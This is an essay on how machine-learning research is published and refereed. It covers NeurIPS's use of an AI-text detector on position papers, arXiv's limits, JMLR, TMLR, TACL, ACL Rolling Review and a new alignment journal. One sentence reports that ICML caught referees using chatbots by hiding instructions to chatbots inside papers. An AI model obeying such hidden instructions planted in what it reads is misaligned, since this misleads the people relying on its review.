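A paper scored in windows of 300 words can reach 100% even if a chatbot wrote only part of each page. The chairs therefore switched to windows of about 100 words, and the share of position papers scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. When they tried the shorter windows on ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT, only seven scored 90% or more, and none scored 100%. With the shorter windows, a 90% cut-off would therefore miss some entirely machine-written papers, but it would wrongly accuse fewer people.

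The chairs combined the score with other evidence:

| Score | Other evidence | Papers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None needed | 77 | Rejected |
| 80% or more | An author had submitted several solo papers, at least one above this score, or had another desk rejection | 79 | Rejected |
| 50% or more | Authors declared that they had not used AI, or declared nothing | 22 | Rejected |
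| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Asked for drafts |

The first three groups total 178 papers, or 18.4% of submissions, and their authors normally could not appeal. For the other 123, authors had until 15 June to send a link to a version history. It had to show the paper before any AI use, after the heaviest AI editing and in its final form, with an analysis showing that the AI had added no substance of its own.

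The chairs rejected only 77 papers on the score alone, although about 123 scored 90% or more if the 12.7% figure is right. The other 46 may be in the second and third rows, if the chairs gave priority to the additional evidence. However, 12.7% is also the share of authors they asked for drafts, so one of the two figures could be an error.

### The dispute over false positives

Pangram's software has a reported false positive rate below 0.1%, which would mean less than one wrongly flagged paper in 970. As their own control, the chairs used the 159 papers from FAccT 2022, which came out before ChatGPT, and none scored as high as 50%. This is good evidence that false positives are rare, but finding none in 159 papers can't rule out a true rate of nearly 2%, or about 18 of the 970 papers.

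Most disputes, however, will be about papers that a person wrote and a chatbot polished, rather than papers written without AI. Whether the policy permits these papers depends on how much polishing there was. The chairs had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 edit ten 100-word passages from the FAccT papers in a dozen ways. The detector flagged the clearly forbidden uses, such as text generated from a one-sentence plan, but none of the passages with permitted editing. It also never flagged a passage in which the AI had written 20% or less.

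Ten passages are so few that getting all ten right is compatible with an error rate of one in four per passage. Errors within a paper probably aren't independent, because an author's style and editing habits are much the same on every page. If they were independent, a paper of fifty windows would almost never have forty wrongly flagged. Translation is a particular worry, since the chairs class it as borderline and a paper drafted in Korean and translated by a chatbot will have machine wording throughout.

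BestHub's *When NeurIPS Flags Your Paper as AI‑Generated*, prompted by a Reddit complaint from an author whose paper NeurIPS had rejected, argues that the process is partly circular. A high detector score casts doubt on the author's declaration, and the doubtful declaration then becomes a reason to reject the paper. This objection applies most clearly to the 22 papers in the third group. Suppose two papers score 60%. One author admits to using AI for copy-editing, and the paper goes on to the referees. The other truthfully declares that they wrote every word, and the paper is rejected with no appeal. The chairs can reply that a false declaration itself breaks the rules, but here the detector is the only evidence that the declaration was false.

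The second group has a milder version of the same problem. If the software misreads one person's style, it will probably misread all of that person's papers, and each rejection then counts against their next paper. *An analysis of AI generated content*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used the same detector on another set of submissions and found higher scores for solo papers and for people with several first-author papers. This fits the chairs' suspicion of prolific solo authors but isn't independent support, since any bias in the detector would affect both results. The post also notes that Pangram measures writing style and can't detect whether AI did the research.

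ICML got much firmer proof against referees by hiding instructions to chatbots. No similar method is available for authors, who control their own text. The chairs expect version histories to become the normal form of proof. That seems fairer than a score, but it favours people whose online editor saves every change over those who overwrite a single file.

### Opinion without an editor

Medical journals usually publish commentary because their editors invited it or liked it. The position-paper tracks also give a field somewhere to argue about its own practices, but they choose papers by anonymous refereeing. This gives a student with a good argument a better chance than they would have with an editor who commissions pieces from acquaintances. However, refereeing takes months, since the 2026 track followed the main track's schedule, while medical journals published their first comments on ChatGPT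 within weeks.

NeurIPS also publishes accepted position papers in its proceedings, so an opinion piece counts on a CV in a way that a replication from the reproducibility track doesn't. This gives researchers a strong reason to submit opinion pieces and may help explain why so many people use chatbots to write them.

Requiring acceptance first delays authors as well as readers. Before the rule, authors could post a position paper on arXiv the day they submitted it to a conference, with a date to prove who had the idea first. Now a position paper sent to NeurIPS waits more than four months for a decision. Surveys wait longer, since NeurIPS doesn't take them and the Artificial Intelligence Journal takes more than a year on average to accept a paper. That delay might not matter much for a survey of proofs about search algorithms, but a survey of AI agents would be badly out of date.

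Rejected authors have the most to lose from arXiv's limits on position papers. NeurIPS rejected 456 position papers in 2025 after full consideration, and since the end of that October, any that weren't already on arXiv have had to be accepted by another refereed venue first. Their authors can still post them elsewhere. Stanford Libraries responded to the rule by inviting Stanford's computer scientists to use its repository, which gives each paper a permanent identifier. Well-known researchers can put an essay on a blog and expect people to read it. Newcomers without a university library or a following had more need of arXiv, where their papers would have appeared in the same daily listing as everyone else's.

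## JMLR and TMLR: journals made for machine learning

arXiv's limits respond to a flood of papers. In 2000, machine learning researchers were more worried about a shortage of readers. The field's main journal was still *Machine Learning*. Its publisher, the Dutch company Kluwer, charged institutions $1,050 a year and individuals $120.

### A free journal and forty resignations

Leslie Kaelbling, a computer science professor at MIT, founded the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR) in 2000 so that anyone could read its papers online for free. The public announcement that August promised referees' reports within six weeks. Authors kept their copyright. MIT Press sold a printed edition until 2004, when it stopped because it was losing too much money.

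In October 2001, forty members of *Machine Learning*'s editorial board announced that they had resigned. They explained why in Jordan's letter, *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR* (2001), whose signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They wrote that fifteen years earlier, when papers were hard to circulate, a commercial publisher had helped to spread them. Now that the internet could distribute papers, subscriptions mostly kept readers out. They also argued that authors, who received none of the income, should at least expect the journal to distribute their work as widely as possible.

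Robert Holte, who edited *Machine Learning*, disputed parts of this. He pointed out in *Constructive response and policy from Kluwer* that a third of the board had stayed. He also wrote that Kluwer had added so many pages that the price per page was only a penny above its 1996 level. Kluwer (2001) put the output at more than 1,300 pages a year, so a library paying $1,050 paid about 81 cents a page. This was little help to libraries that couldn't afford the full subscription.

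The journal's public reply, *Machine Learning journal*, added that all its papers were now free on Kluwer's website and that authors could post copies on their own pages. It said the improvements had been made in the previous twelve months. A *Boston Globe* article that JMLR reprints reports that Kluwer relaxed its rule on personal pages only after the resignations. By either account, the change came after JMLR had opened, so competition from a free journal probably contributed to it.

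Holte told the *Globe* that a new journal couldn't call itself the field's flagship without a record of publishing highly cited papers. Shai Ben-David, another board member who stayed, expected that the editors of an online journal would be tempted to accept too many papers because it had no page budget. But JMLR came first among 74 AI journals in the 2002 citation rankings, and its acceptance rate fell from 33% in 2007 to 17% in 2021, according to Pedregosa and colleagues. The journal has run with one paid job, a part-time editorial assistant, and web storage that would cost about $100 a month if MIT didn't provide it.

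### Why conferences kept their place

The resignations addressed who could read and own a paper, but not the reasons computer scientists preferred conferences: speed, fixed dates and the meeting itself. The Computing Research Association had also recently told universities, in a 1999 memo, to take conference papers seriously, so fewer authors needed a journal article to keep their jobs.

JMLR didn't stay fast either. By 2021, authors whose papers went to referees waited a median of 187 days for the first reports, more than four times the six weeks promised in 2000. Submissions had doubled between 2018 and 2020, and the average action editor's load had grown from 4.5 papers a year in 2010 to 11.7 in 2020. JMLR warns authors that a paper may take longer if it arrives while a major conference is refereeing. Both rely on the same volunteers, who have to meet the conference's deadline.

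JMLR was also small, publishing 290 papers in 2021, fewer than NeurIPS had accepted in 2014. Because JMLR accepts extended versions of conference papers, authors could publish at NeurIPS first and decide later whether to submit a longer version to JMLR.

Bengio, who had signed the 2001 letter, was still arguing for journal-style refereeing in 2020. He thought repeated rounds of feedback would improve the results and that journal articles would make it easier to work with people in fields that don't count conference papers.

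### How TMLR handles a paper

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) opened on 24 March 2022 for the short papers that authors usually send to conferences. In 2015, JMLR's editors had already discussed a journal modelled on *PLOS ONE*, a large journal that publishes research if it is sound and leaves readers to judge its importance.

Authors submit to TMLR anonymously through OpenReview, on any day the journal is open. According to TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, within a week the editors-in-chief assign an action editor, who can reject the paper at once or find at least three referees. If the paper goes to referees, it becomes public, still without the authors' names, and people who weren't asked can offer to referee it.

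TMLR referees have two weeks for a paper of up to 12 pages and four weeks for a longer one. They get one paper at a time and, by default, six a year. Authors see each report as it arrives, but the other referees and the public see nothing until all three are in, so that referees don't copy one another. Reports contain no score. Authors then have at least two weeks to reply and can upload revised versions of the paper, which NeurIPS doesn't allow. Referees recommend a decision only after that.

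The action editor can accept the paper, accept it with minor revisions, or reject it, with or without an invitation to resubmit. Rejected papers and their reports stay publicly available online, and the papers remain anonymous unless the authors choose to add their names. Authors who do so can no longer send TMLR a revised version.

This openness helps survey authors get around the delay from arXiv's 2025 rule. A survey submitted to TMLR can be read by anyone on OpenReview within weeks, and if TMLR accepts it, the authors have the proof of peer review that arXiv requires.

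### Evidence and interest

TMLR's editors judge a paper on whether convincing evidence supports its claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings. The journal deliberately left the words "significant", "impactful" and "novel" out of its *Acceptance Criteria*. Referees can't reject a paper because its method is unoriginal or falls short of the best benchmark score, and if they are unsure whether anyone would be interested, they should assume that someone would.

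When the claims go beyond the evidence, authors can run more experiments or claim less. For example, a group might claim that its training method improves language models in general after testing it on only two small ones. A conference referee might call the evaluation limited and recommend rejection. At TMLR, the group can resolve the objection by limiting the claim to small models, as long as some readers would still be interested in the narrower result.

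TMLR can reject a paper for lack of interest, such as a student's class report that reruns a published experiment and learns nothing general. A replication that works out when a method breaks down can still be accepted. JMLR sets a higher bar, since authors should make clear how the work advances understanding and "why the advance matters".

### Certifications

TMLR's editors judge a paper's importance after accepting it, by attaching labels called certifications. The Outstanding Certification is equivalent to a best paper award, and the editors can give it a year or more after publication. The Featured Certification is roughly equivalent to a conference spotlight. Reproducibility Certifications go to replications that add their own analysis, and an Expert Certification means only that an author is one of the journal's best referees.

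TMLR gives its Survey Certification to surveys that are exceptionally thorough or insightful. It also accepts surveys without the certification if they draw new connections, identify trends or point to open problems. JMLR's founders invited "extremely well-written surveys" in 2000, but the journal now publishes surveys only occasionally, by invitation.

In one week of January 2026, TMLR (2026) gave Survey Certifications to a paper on fast weight programming, which links neural networks to neurobiology, and to a review of offline optimisation. It also accepted a survey on formal methods in robotics without certifying it that week. The labels aren't always a good guide to content. *BrowserAgent* received a Reproducibility Certification that week, but its abstract presents a new web-browsing system and doesn't mention reproducing anything.

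### How fast, and how selective

The *2024 TMLR Annual Report* (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) counted about 150 submissions a month, up from roughly 100 in 2022 and 2023. The journal published 908 papers in 2024, up from 550 in 2023. It accepted 69% of the papers that reached a decision after peer review, or 51% counting withdrawn and desk-rejected papers.

TMLR's median time to a decision on papers of conference length was 97 days, six days longer than in 2023. NeurIPS took 126 days that year. If everyone met TMLR's deadlines, a decision would take 60 to 70 days, and the author FAQ on JMLR's website suggests about nine weeks.

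Robertson, in *How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take?* (2026), looked at where some of the delay comes from. Zachary Robertson downloaded the public timestamps for 4,865 decided papers and measured the gap between the third report and the decision. TMLR's guidance allows five weeks. The median was 45 days, 82.5% of papers took longer than 35 days, and one in ten took more than 72. (His text dates the data to February 2025, but TMLR had received far fewer than his 5,844 submissions by then, so February 2026 must be right.)

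Medians don't subtract exactly, but these suggest that a typical paper spends roughly seven weeks getting its three reports and six and a half weeks after that. The ideal schedule allows about four weeks for the first stage and five for the second. Most of the delay therefore comes before the discussion starts, which fits the action editors' complaint to Cho and colleagues that responsive referees are hard to find. Yet the journal had 2,026 referees, who at six papers each could in principle cover about 4,000 submissions a year, more than twice the number it received.

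Robertson also found that slow papers were rejected about as often as quick ones, around 28% of the time, and concluded that the extra wait was pure delay. That conclusion is a little too strong, because time spent persuading authors to fix a paper would also leave the rejection rate unchanged if the fixes worked.

| | JMLR | TMLR |
|---|---|---|
| Length | up to 35 pages without extra delay | up to 12 pages on the fast schedule |
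| Extended conference papers | accepted | refused |
| Surveys | by invitation | accepted |
| Papers published | 290 (2021) | 908 (2024) |
| Acceptance rate, all submissions | 17% (2021) | 51% (2024) |
| Median wait | 187 days to first reports (2021) | 97 days to a decision, 113 for long papers (2024) |

Cho and colleagues put JMLR's 2021 wait at over 200 days, so one of the two figures is slightly wrong. The acceptance rates are also an imperfect comparison of the journals' standards. JMLR counts a paper that needs major changes as rejected, while TMLR lets authors make such changes during the discussion. Authors with modest results also presumably send them to TMLR rather than JMLR.

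### Pauses and quotas

TMLR accepts submissions year-round except for about a month over the winter holidays. It closed from 2 December 2025 to 5 January 2026, as it had over the previous holidays. The editors originally planned to pause submissions if they received more papers than they could handle, which Hadsell, Cho and Larochelle (2022), in *TMLR is now accepting submissions*, calculated as 150 a month for 150 action editors. In its notices for the December closures, TMLR gives only the holidays as the reason.

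In June 2026 the editors chose to limit submissions per author instead, because submissions were growing rapidly. A fixed number of papers per person counts a solo paper and a ten-author paper the same, and can stop a student from submitting because the supervisor has reached the limit. Counting a ten-author paper as a tenth of a paper for each author lets people submit more by adding names. Nihar Shah, one of TMLR's editors-in-chief, proposed a rule between these two in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?* (2026).

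In his generalised rule, each author starts the year with a budget, and a paper with *a* authors reduces each author's budget by 1/(1 + 2⁻ᵖ + 3⁻ᵖ + … + *a*⁻ᵖ). When *p* is 0, this is an equal split. With larger values of *p*, adding co-authors lowers each person's deduction by less. TMLR gives everyone a budget of 2 and sets *p* at about 0.54, so that a person who always has eight co-authors can submit nine papers a year. Someone who always writes alone can submit two, and someone who always works in groups of five can submit six. Referees and action editors get double the budget. Desk-rejected papers still use up the budget.

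Shah proves that padding the author list can't raise a lead author's total credit if *p* is 1, but warns that it can when *p* is lower. In his model, the lead author of a nine-person paper gets about 35% of the credit, so nine such papers are worth 3.2 solo papers, and the same person could submit only two papers alone. TMLR has accepted some risk of gaming in return for a limit that is more lenient for large groups. The risk seems tolerable because each paper also counts against every added author's limit. Nine people who put all their names on everything could submit nine papers in total, compared with 18 if they each submitted alone.

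The editors have also changed the refereeing. Since July 2026, every submission has received one AI-written report, limited to soundness, alongside the human reports. In September, TMLR published Shah's account of inviting authors to discuss ten submissions that were heading for desk rejection. Most couldn't answer basic or technical questions about their own papers. From January 2027, some authors will have to pass an automated interview before their paper goes to referees, according to TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026).

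In the same post the editors say they will expect projects to be "much more ambitious" than a year or two ago, because AI lets people do more with the same effort. TMLR's policies still commit it to accepting papers with modest contributions. Unless the editors can define ambition by the amount of work, a referee judging whether a project is ambitious enough will be making much the same judgement of importance that the journal was set up to avoid.

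### From journal to conference

Publishing a paper in a journal doesn't include presenting it at a conference, and the journals have tried several ways to provide that. In 2013 JMLR let leading conferences run a "JMLR track" that took submissions straight into the journal. ICLR invited TMLR's Featured and Outstanding papers to be presented in 2024 and widened the invitation for 2025, when 75 papers qualified.

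Since October 2025, TMLR has been part of a single scheme for presenting journal papers at NeurIPS, ICLR or ICML. Engelhardt, Larochelle and Murray describe the scheme in *The NeurIPS/ICLR/ICML Journal-to-Conference Track*, and they modelled it on TACL, a computational linguistics journal. Any recent JMLR paper qualifies unless it extends a conference paper by the same authors. A TMLR paper also needs a Featured, Outstanding or "J2C" certification. The J2C certification depends on whether the paper's referees and action editor thought it suitable for a conference. Authors apply to one of the three conferences, which accepts every eligible paper without further review until its places run out.

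ICLR and ICML each had 150 places for journal papers in 2026, equal to less than 3% of the conference's own accepted papers. Presenters get a poster, but their papers don't appear in the conference proceedings. A committee that counts NeurIPS or ICML papers will therefore see a journal article, whose value depends on whether the committee recognises the journal. Scopus only began indexing TMLR in January 2025. Authors had asked for this because some universities don't count papers that are missing from the big databases.

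Of the 88 papers in NeurIPS's 2026 Journal Track, 64 come from TMLR, 16 from JMLR and eight from the *Annals of Statistics*. Together they add about 1% to the main track's 7,896 papers. The 2025 track had 34 papers, with 14 from JMLR, 20 from the *Annals* and none from TMLR (NeurIPS, 2025). Almost all of the growth came from TMLR, and the *Annals*' share shrank, although NeurIPS still describes the track's purpose as linking machine learning with statistics.

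The Reinforcement Learning Conference is going further by letting authors submit all year. It has always published its papers in a journal but has refereed them in one annual round. According to the journal's announcement, *The Reinforcement Learning Journal is now accepting submissions* (2026), year-round submission begins in October 2026, and papers accepted by about May 2027 go to that year's meeting. The organisers expect better-matched referees, because an annual round assigns whoever is available. Authors take on a new risk, because the meeting their paper goes to now depends on its acceptance date, which they don't control.

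### Do the rules bring in different work?

TMLR clearly makes room for surveys and replications. NeurIPS's main track doesn't take surveys and rarely rewards replications. In 2024, TMLR gave out 28 Survey Certifications, twice as many as in 2023, and 22 Reproducibility Certifications, nearly three times as many. Papers with these labels made up about 5.5% of the journal's papers that year. The true share could be higher or lower, because some surveys have no label and some labels look doubtful.

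There is little evidence about the other nine-tenths or so. The TMLR papers at NeurIPS 2026 include a convergence proof for Muon, a training algorithm, and a study of how to train language models to write database queries. Either would fit in the main track. But referees chose these papers partly because they suited a conference, so they don't show what TMLR publishes that conferences wouldn't. *A Generalist Agent*, the first paper to win the Outstanding Certification, was a large Google DeepMind project that would have been welcome at any conference.

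Nobody seems to have compared the topics or citations of TMLR papers with those of conference papers from the same years. A raw comparison of citations would be misleading because TMLR accepts papers that its referees know to be modest. JMLR's articles are longer than conference papers by design, more because of its page limits and the extended conference papers it publishes than because of how referees judge them.

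TMLR already collects better data, because the referees and action editor say whether each accepted paper would suit a conference. The papers marked "no" benefit most from the journal's rules. Counting them by topic and following their citations for a few years would show what those rules add. The conferences' insistence on significance would look sensible if most of these papers turned out to be minor variations on known methods, and harmful if a fair number later proved useful.

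## Computational linguistics: journal review joined to conferences

Ten years before TMLR opened, researchers in computational linguistics started a journal whose authors could present their papers at the field's conferences. Computational linguists write programs that process human language, and much of their recent work is on language models. Their society, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), runs a yearly conference, also called ACL, and several others, including EMNLP (Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing) and its North American meeting, NAACL. Since 2020 the society has also published Findings, volumes of sound papers not accepted for a conference's main programme. In 2021 it added a shared refereeing service, ACL Rolling Review.

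### TACL

The blog post *Open access computational linguistics* (Earning My Turns, 2007) argued that conferences take up referees' time, which slows the journals and drives authors to send even more papers to conferences. It called instead for a fast, free journal whose editors could learn which referees were careful and prompt.

The society launched *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (TACL) in 2012. In *Launch of Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics (TACL)*, its first editors, Collins and Lin, promised conference-length papers, a deadline on the first of every month and quick decisions. According to ACL's *2012Q3 Reports* (2012), six papers arrived for the first round, in May, and referees finished 17 of the 18 reports by the end of that month. The editors rejected five papers outright and invited a revision of the sixth.

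Authors can present an accepted paper at one of the society's conferences that year or the next, with no further refereeing. TACL's *Submissions* sets a date by which the editors must have fully accepted the paper, typically a few weeks before the conference announces its own decisions. Submitting by a particular day does not guarantee that a paper will be fully accepted in time.

TACL's editors can accept a paper, accept it subject to specified changes, reject it but invite a revised version, or reject it and bar resubmission for at least a year. Suppose the referees want a group to test its translation system on another language. If the editor accepts the paper subject to that change, the group only has to run the test and report the result, even if it is bad. If the editor rejects the paper and invites a revised version, a bad result can lead to another rejection.

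Since May 2024 the editor has also had to tell authors which criticisms they must address. Previously, authors might have had to answer every comment in three long reports. Under TACL's *Instructions and Quick-tips for Action Editors*, the editor lists mandatory revisions that authors can finish within three months and should reject a paper that needs more work. Referees check the new version against the list and should raise new problems only in rare cases.

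TACL received 739 submissions in 2024 and had accepted 93 of them, about one in eight, by the time of ACL's *2025Q1 Reports* (2025). It received another 414 in the first half of 2025, and the editors desk-rejected about a quarter of these for formatting errors and about another quarter for falling below the journal's standards (ACL's *2025Q3 Reports*, 2025). TACL holds surveys to the same standard of originality as other papers and limits them to ten pages, so they are harder to publish there than in TMLR.

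The journal has stayed fairly fast. Kamoi (2024) reports in *TACL Submission Process (2024)* receiving a first decision within two months and answers to later revisions in about a week. But TACL (2026) warned in July of longer waits because submissions had risen and referees were harder to find. In November it limited first authors to one new paper every three months, unless they serve as action editors or standing referees.

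TACL supplies a small part of the conferences' programmes. The ACL conference in July 2026 included 27 TACL papers, compared with 2,296 that it had accepted itself.

### Findings

Findings accepts some papers that authors would otherwise send to the next conference. ACL considers papers for Findings automatically, according to its *Main Conference* call for papers. At the 2025 and 2026 conferences, authors presented Findings posters alongside those from the main programme.

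Findings could reduce the load on referees. In 2026 the conference accepted 18.9% of submissions for the main programme and another 17.8% for Findings. If every paper had the same chance of acceptance each time and authors stopped after four tries, they would submit each paper 3.0 times on average without Findings and 2.3 times with it, so referees would have about a quarter less to read. The real saving is probably smaller, because some authors will turn down Findings and try again for the main programme.

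Critics often object that Findings raises the number of publications without giving researchers a reason to write fewer, better papers. It also creates a lower rank of paper, which hiring committees may or may not count as an ACL paper.

### One paper in Rolling Review

In ACL Rolling Review, referees and an area chair assess a paper, without accepting or rejecting it, before its authors apply to any conference. For example, a group hoping to present a paper at the ACL conference in San Diego in July 2026 could submit it that January. Referees had until 7 February to send their reports. The authors could reply, and the area chair had until 3 March to write a summary with an overall score.

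The group could then "commit" the paper, which means sending it and its reports to a conference, where senior area chairs recommend a decision and the programme chairs make it. Or the group could revise the paper and submit it to a later cycle, but it couldn't do both at once.

A group that revises its paper must link to the earlier version and answer each criticism, either by describing a change or by arguing against making one. Where possible, the new version goes back to the same referees and area chair, unless the authors justify a change. New referees can't see the old reports until they have written their own. This keeps the old reports from biasing them, but they may raise new objections.

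This resembles a journal's major revision, but at TACL an editor decides what the authors must fix and whether they have fixed it. In Rolling Review, the conference's programme chairs, who never asked for the changes, can turn the paper down even if the referees and area chair are satisfied. The 2026 chairs considered the balance of the programme as well as the recommendations. The next cycle began in March, so a group that wanted to use it had at most four weeks to revise, compared with three months at TACL.

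Sending a paper back to the same referees also works badly if they were careless the first time. An author writing as gucci-j (2025) complained that the system can be unfair to authors who have improved a paper in response to feedback, and that the organisers should either enforce the rules for resubmission or abolish resubmission. This is one person's account, but journal authors run the same risk, and they at least have an editor who could overrule the referee.

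### Authors still write for the conference

Authors were slow to adopt Rolling Review when it was optional. In 2023 the ACL conference took submissions both ways, and received 4,559 directly and only 305 through Rolling Review (ACL, 2023). It later required authors to use Rolling Review, as did EMNLP in 2025 and the European meeting, EACL, in 2026. NAACL and COLING, a conference run by a separate organisation, are sharing the October 2026 cycle for their 2027 meetings (NAACL's *Main conference papers* explains how authors choose between them).

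Cycles have also become longer, going from six weeks in April 2022 to eight that October and ten in May 2025, which leaves room for five a year. A paper that needs two cycles therefore takes about five months before any conference considers it, roughly as long as NeurIPS takes to reach a decision.

Most authors still aim for the last cycle before the conference they want. Of the papers committed to ACL 2026, 88% came from the January cycle and 10.4% from the previous October, according to ACL's *The 64th Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2026). The other 1.6% had reviews from May or July 2025. Some of the January papers may have been revisions of earlier submissions, but the chairs don't say how many. With rolling submission, authors no longer have to start again after every rejection, but it has done much less to spread the work across the year.

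The conference's acceptance rate depends on which stage one counts from:

| ACL 2026 | Papers | Share of 12,148 submissions | Share of 6,564 committed papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main programme | 2,296 | 18.9% | 35.0% |
| Findings | 2,163 | 17.8% | 33.0% |
| Either | 4,459 | 36.7% | 67.9% |

The conference reports the lower rates. Nearly half of the submissions were never committed to it, because their authors revised them, chose another conference or gave up, or the organisers desk-rejected them. The last column is the relevant one for an author who already has good reports and is deciding whether to commit.

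Some serious faults got through both stages of review. While checking final versions, the chairs rejected more than 100 accepted papers for citing publications that don't exist. Software had flagged the references and people had confirmed the result. Rolling Review had already desk-rejected other submissions for the same fault, but only where referees happened to notice it.

### Too few referees

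In January 2026, Rolling Review had 10,518 submissions and 8,633 qualified referees. In May, when authors were aiming for EMNLP, it had 17,087 submissions and 10,636 qualified referees, according to *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026). At three reports per paper, the average load rose from 3.7 to 4.8 reports per referee. The number of qualified area chairs hardly changed, so each had about 12 papers instead of seven, close to the load at NeurIPS in 2025.

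The editors responded by lowering the qualifications for referees and assigning more reviews to people who had submitted several papers. Authors who had asked for a light reviewing load were angry to receive a heavy one. The editors apologised for announcing the change late and for their sometimes abrupt replies, but said they couldn't reduce anyone's assignments because nobody else was available. They let authors withdraw papers without the usual penalty.

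The rules had already changed several times. From April 2024 one author of each submission had to volunteer as a referee. Some large laboratories named the same senior person as the volunteer on all their papers, so in February 2025 Rolling Review began asking for four reports for each paper a volunteer represented, up to 16 (*Changes to reviewing workload requirement starting from February cycle* (2025)). Three months later it required every qualified author to referee, including those on sabbatical, heads of department and retired professors.

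The September 2026 policy is much stricter. Every submission must name a qualified person who will referee or serve as an area chair and who vouches that the paper is ready for a leading conference. This person need not be an author but can represent only two submissions. Papers without one enter a lottery for the remaining refereeing time, and the organisers can desk-reject those not drawn. Nobody may submit more than 20 papers in a cycle, or more than five as first author.

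ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) reports that 38% of the May submissions came from authors with no publication record the editors could find. Without those papers, the cycle would have had about 10,600 submissions, almost the same as in January. But most of those who submitted without contributing a referee had only one paper each, so many may have been ordinary newcomers. The editors considered letting newcomers submit one paper without contributing a referee, but decided the reviewing system couldn't support it. They have widened the qualifications for referees and plan to match newcomers with mentors.

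The lottery also covers revised papers, which weakens the revision process, the feature that most resembles a journal. A group could spend three months on an experiment its referees requested and then lose its place by chance. TACL's new limit on first authors exempts revisions that its editors invited.

### What referees are willing to accept

Rolling Review takes a broader range of submissions than the NeurIPS main track, including surveys, position papers, negative results and attempts to reproduce earlier work. Authors can report a small result in a four-page short paper. Survey authors can also meet arXiv's requirement of prior acceptance by having their paper accepted at an ACL conference.

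Getting referees to follow these rules is harder. The guidelines for referees list 17 poor reasons for criticising a paper, such as that its method is too simple, its topic is too narrow or its results don't beat the best existing ones. In May 2026 referees could paste their criticisms into an optional program, REVAS, which checked for ten of the 17. In an earlier trial, it flagged 209 comments in 120 reports, and the referees' revised reports scored better. REVAS itself did the scoring, so the trial doesn't show that authors got fairer reports.

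### Has growth diluted the papers' influence?

*Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a conference that accepts many more papers accepts less important ones, using 60,406 long papers from ACL, EMNLP, NAACL, AAAI, IJCAI, ICLR and NeurIPS between 2014 and 2024. Nearly all the citation counts came from Semantic Scholar, a free database. ACL's median paper had 32 citations, the most of the three language conferences, and fewer than 1% of its papers had none. NAACL had a higher mean, 163 to ACL's 98, but a lower median, 26.

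To connect growth with influence, they defined Quality-Quantity Elasticity (QQE). If *C* is a conference's citations and *N* its number of papers, QQE is (*C* this year / *C* last year) divided by (*N* this year / *N* last year), which equals citations per paper this year divided by citations per paper last year. For example, if a conference grows from 100 papers with 1,000 citations to 200 papers with 1,600, its QQE is 1.6 / 2 = 0.8, because citations per paper fell from ten to eight.

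Ma and colleagues found that QQE had declined at all seven conferences and concluded that influence hadn't kept pace with growth. That conclusion is too strong. Citations per paper fall only when QQE drops below 1, so a decline from 2 to 1.2 means they are still rising, but more slowly. QQE has dropped below 1 in recent years at AAAI, IJCAI and EMNLP, while ICLR and NeurIPS have stayed close to 1. The evidence for dilution is therefore limited to some of the conferences.

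The yearly figures also include negative numbers, such as −2.0 for ACL in 2017, which the formula can't produce because citations and papers are never negative. They may come from dividing one percentage change by another. That ratio is negative whenever a conference's paper count and citations move in opposite directions, whether citations per paper rise or fall.

The analysis by subject has a different weakness. In eight of nine subjects, QQE tended to be lower in years with more papers. But each correlation rests on ten years in which the number of papers mostly rose and QQE mostly fell, so anything else that changed steadily over the decade could produce the same pattern.

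The study's most serious limit for the language conferences is that it leaves out Findings. Between 2025 and 2026, submissions to ACL rose by about 45%, main-programme papers by 35% and Findings papers by 55%. If extra papers dilute a conference's influence, much of the effect at ACL would appear in the Findings volumes that Ma and colleagues excluded. NeurIPS and ICLR publish no such volume, so the comparison favours ACL. Citations per paper are also an uncertain guide to influence when the number of papers that could cite each one is growing so fast.

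### Does the combination travel?

Database researchers had already combined a conference with a journal more completely. In 2008 the organisers of VLDB (Very Large Data Bases), one of the field's two top conferences, turned its proceedings into a journal, the *Proceedings of the VLDB Endowment*. Over the next few years they replaced the annual deadline with monthly deadlines. Referees can ask for a revision and then review it, and authors present accepted papers at a VLDB meeting. The field's other top conference, SIGMOD, began publishing its research papers in a journal in 2023.

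Machine learning has also taken up the idea, through the journal-to-conference scheme and the Reinforcement Learning Conference's year-round submissions. But a full conversion like VLDB's may suit only conferences of moderate size. VLDB publishes a few hundred papers a year, while the May 2026 cycle of Rolling Review alone received 23 times as many submissions as TACL did in all of 2024.

Ehud Reiter (2026), who helps edit TACL, accepts in *What is the purpose of ACL conferences* that the journals couldn't yet handle that many submissions. He suggests lighter refereeing for conferences, perhaps two human reports and no author replies, while the ACL builds up its journals. He also suspects that much of the growth in submissions comes from people who need a certain number of papers for their careers, a pressure that moving to journals wouldn't remove.

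## The Alignment Journal: a new journal for a field of forum posts and preprints

Authors in machine learning and computational linguistics mostly choose among refereed venues, but much of the research on AI alignment, which studies how to make AI systems act as people intend, is never submitted to referees. Researchers post their work on online forums or arXiv, or publish it as reports from their company or nonprofit, and only some of it reaches NeurIPS or another conference. In 2026, a group of alignment researchers started the Alignment Journal to referee part of this work.

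### Where alignment research appears

The best count of the field's literature, now a few years old, comes from *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), which tried to cover all of it. It found 2,138 posts on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site), 1,326 items on blogs and other websites, 707 arXiv papers, 372 manuscripts that weren't on arXiv, and other material. That is about three forum posts for every arXiv paper. Stanford HAI's counts of journal, conference and repository papers would have missed most of this literature.

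The ratio is rough because a post can be a page of notes or a full paper, and some authors publish the same work in both places. It is also easy to collect every post from one site, while finding the alignment papers on arXiv means deciding which ones qualify. The mix differs between subfields and may have changed since 2022. The researchers thought the habit came from a wish to exchange ideas quickly and had left the literature scattered.

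The Alignment Forum opened on 29 October 2018, replacing an older and narrower site, according to *ai alignment forum*, a page on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. The page quotes the founders as saying that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal. They thought an online forum would now do more to coordinate researchers spread across many organisations.

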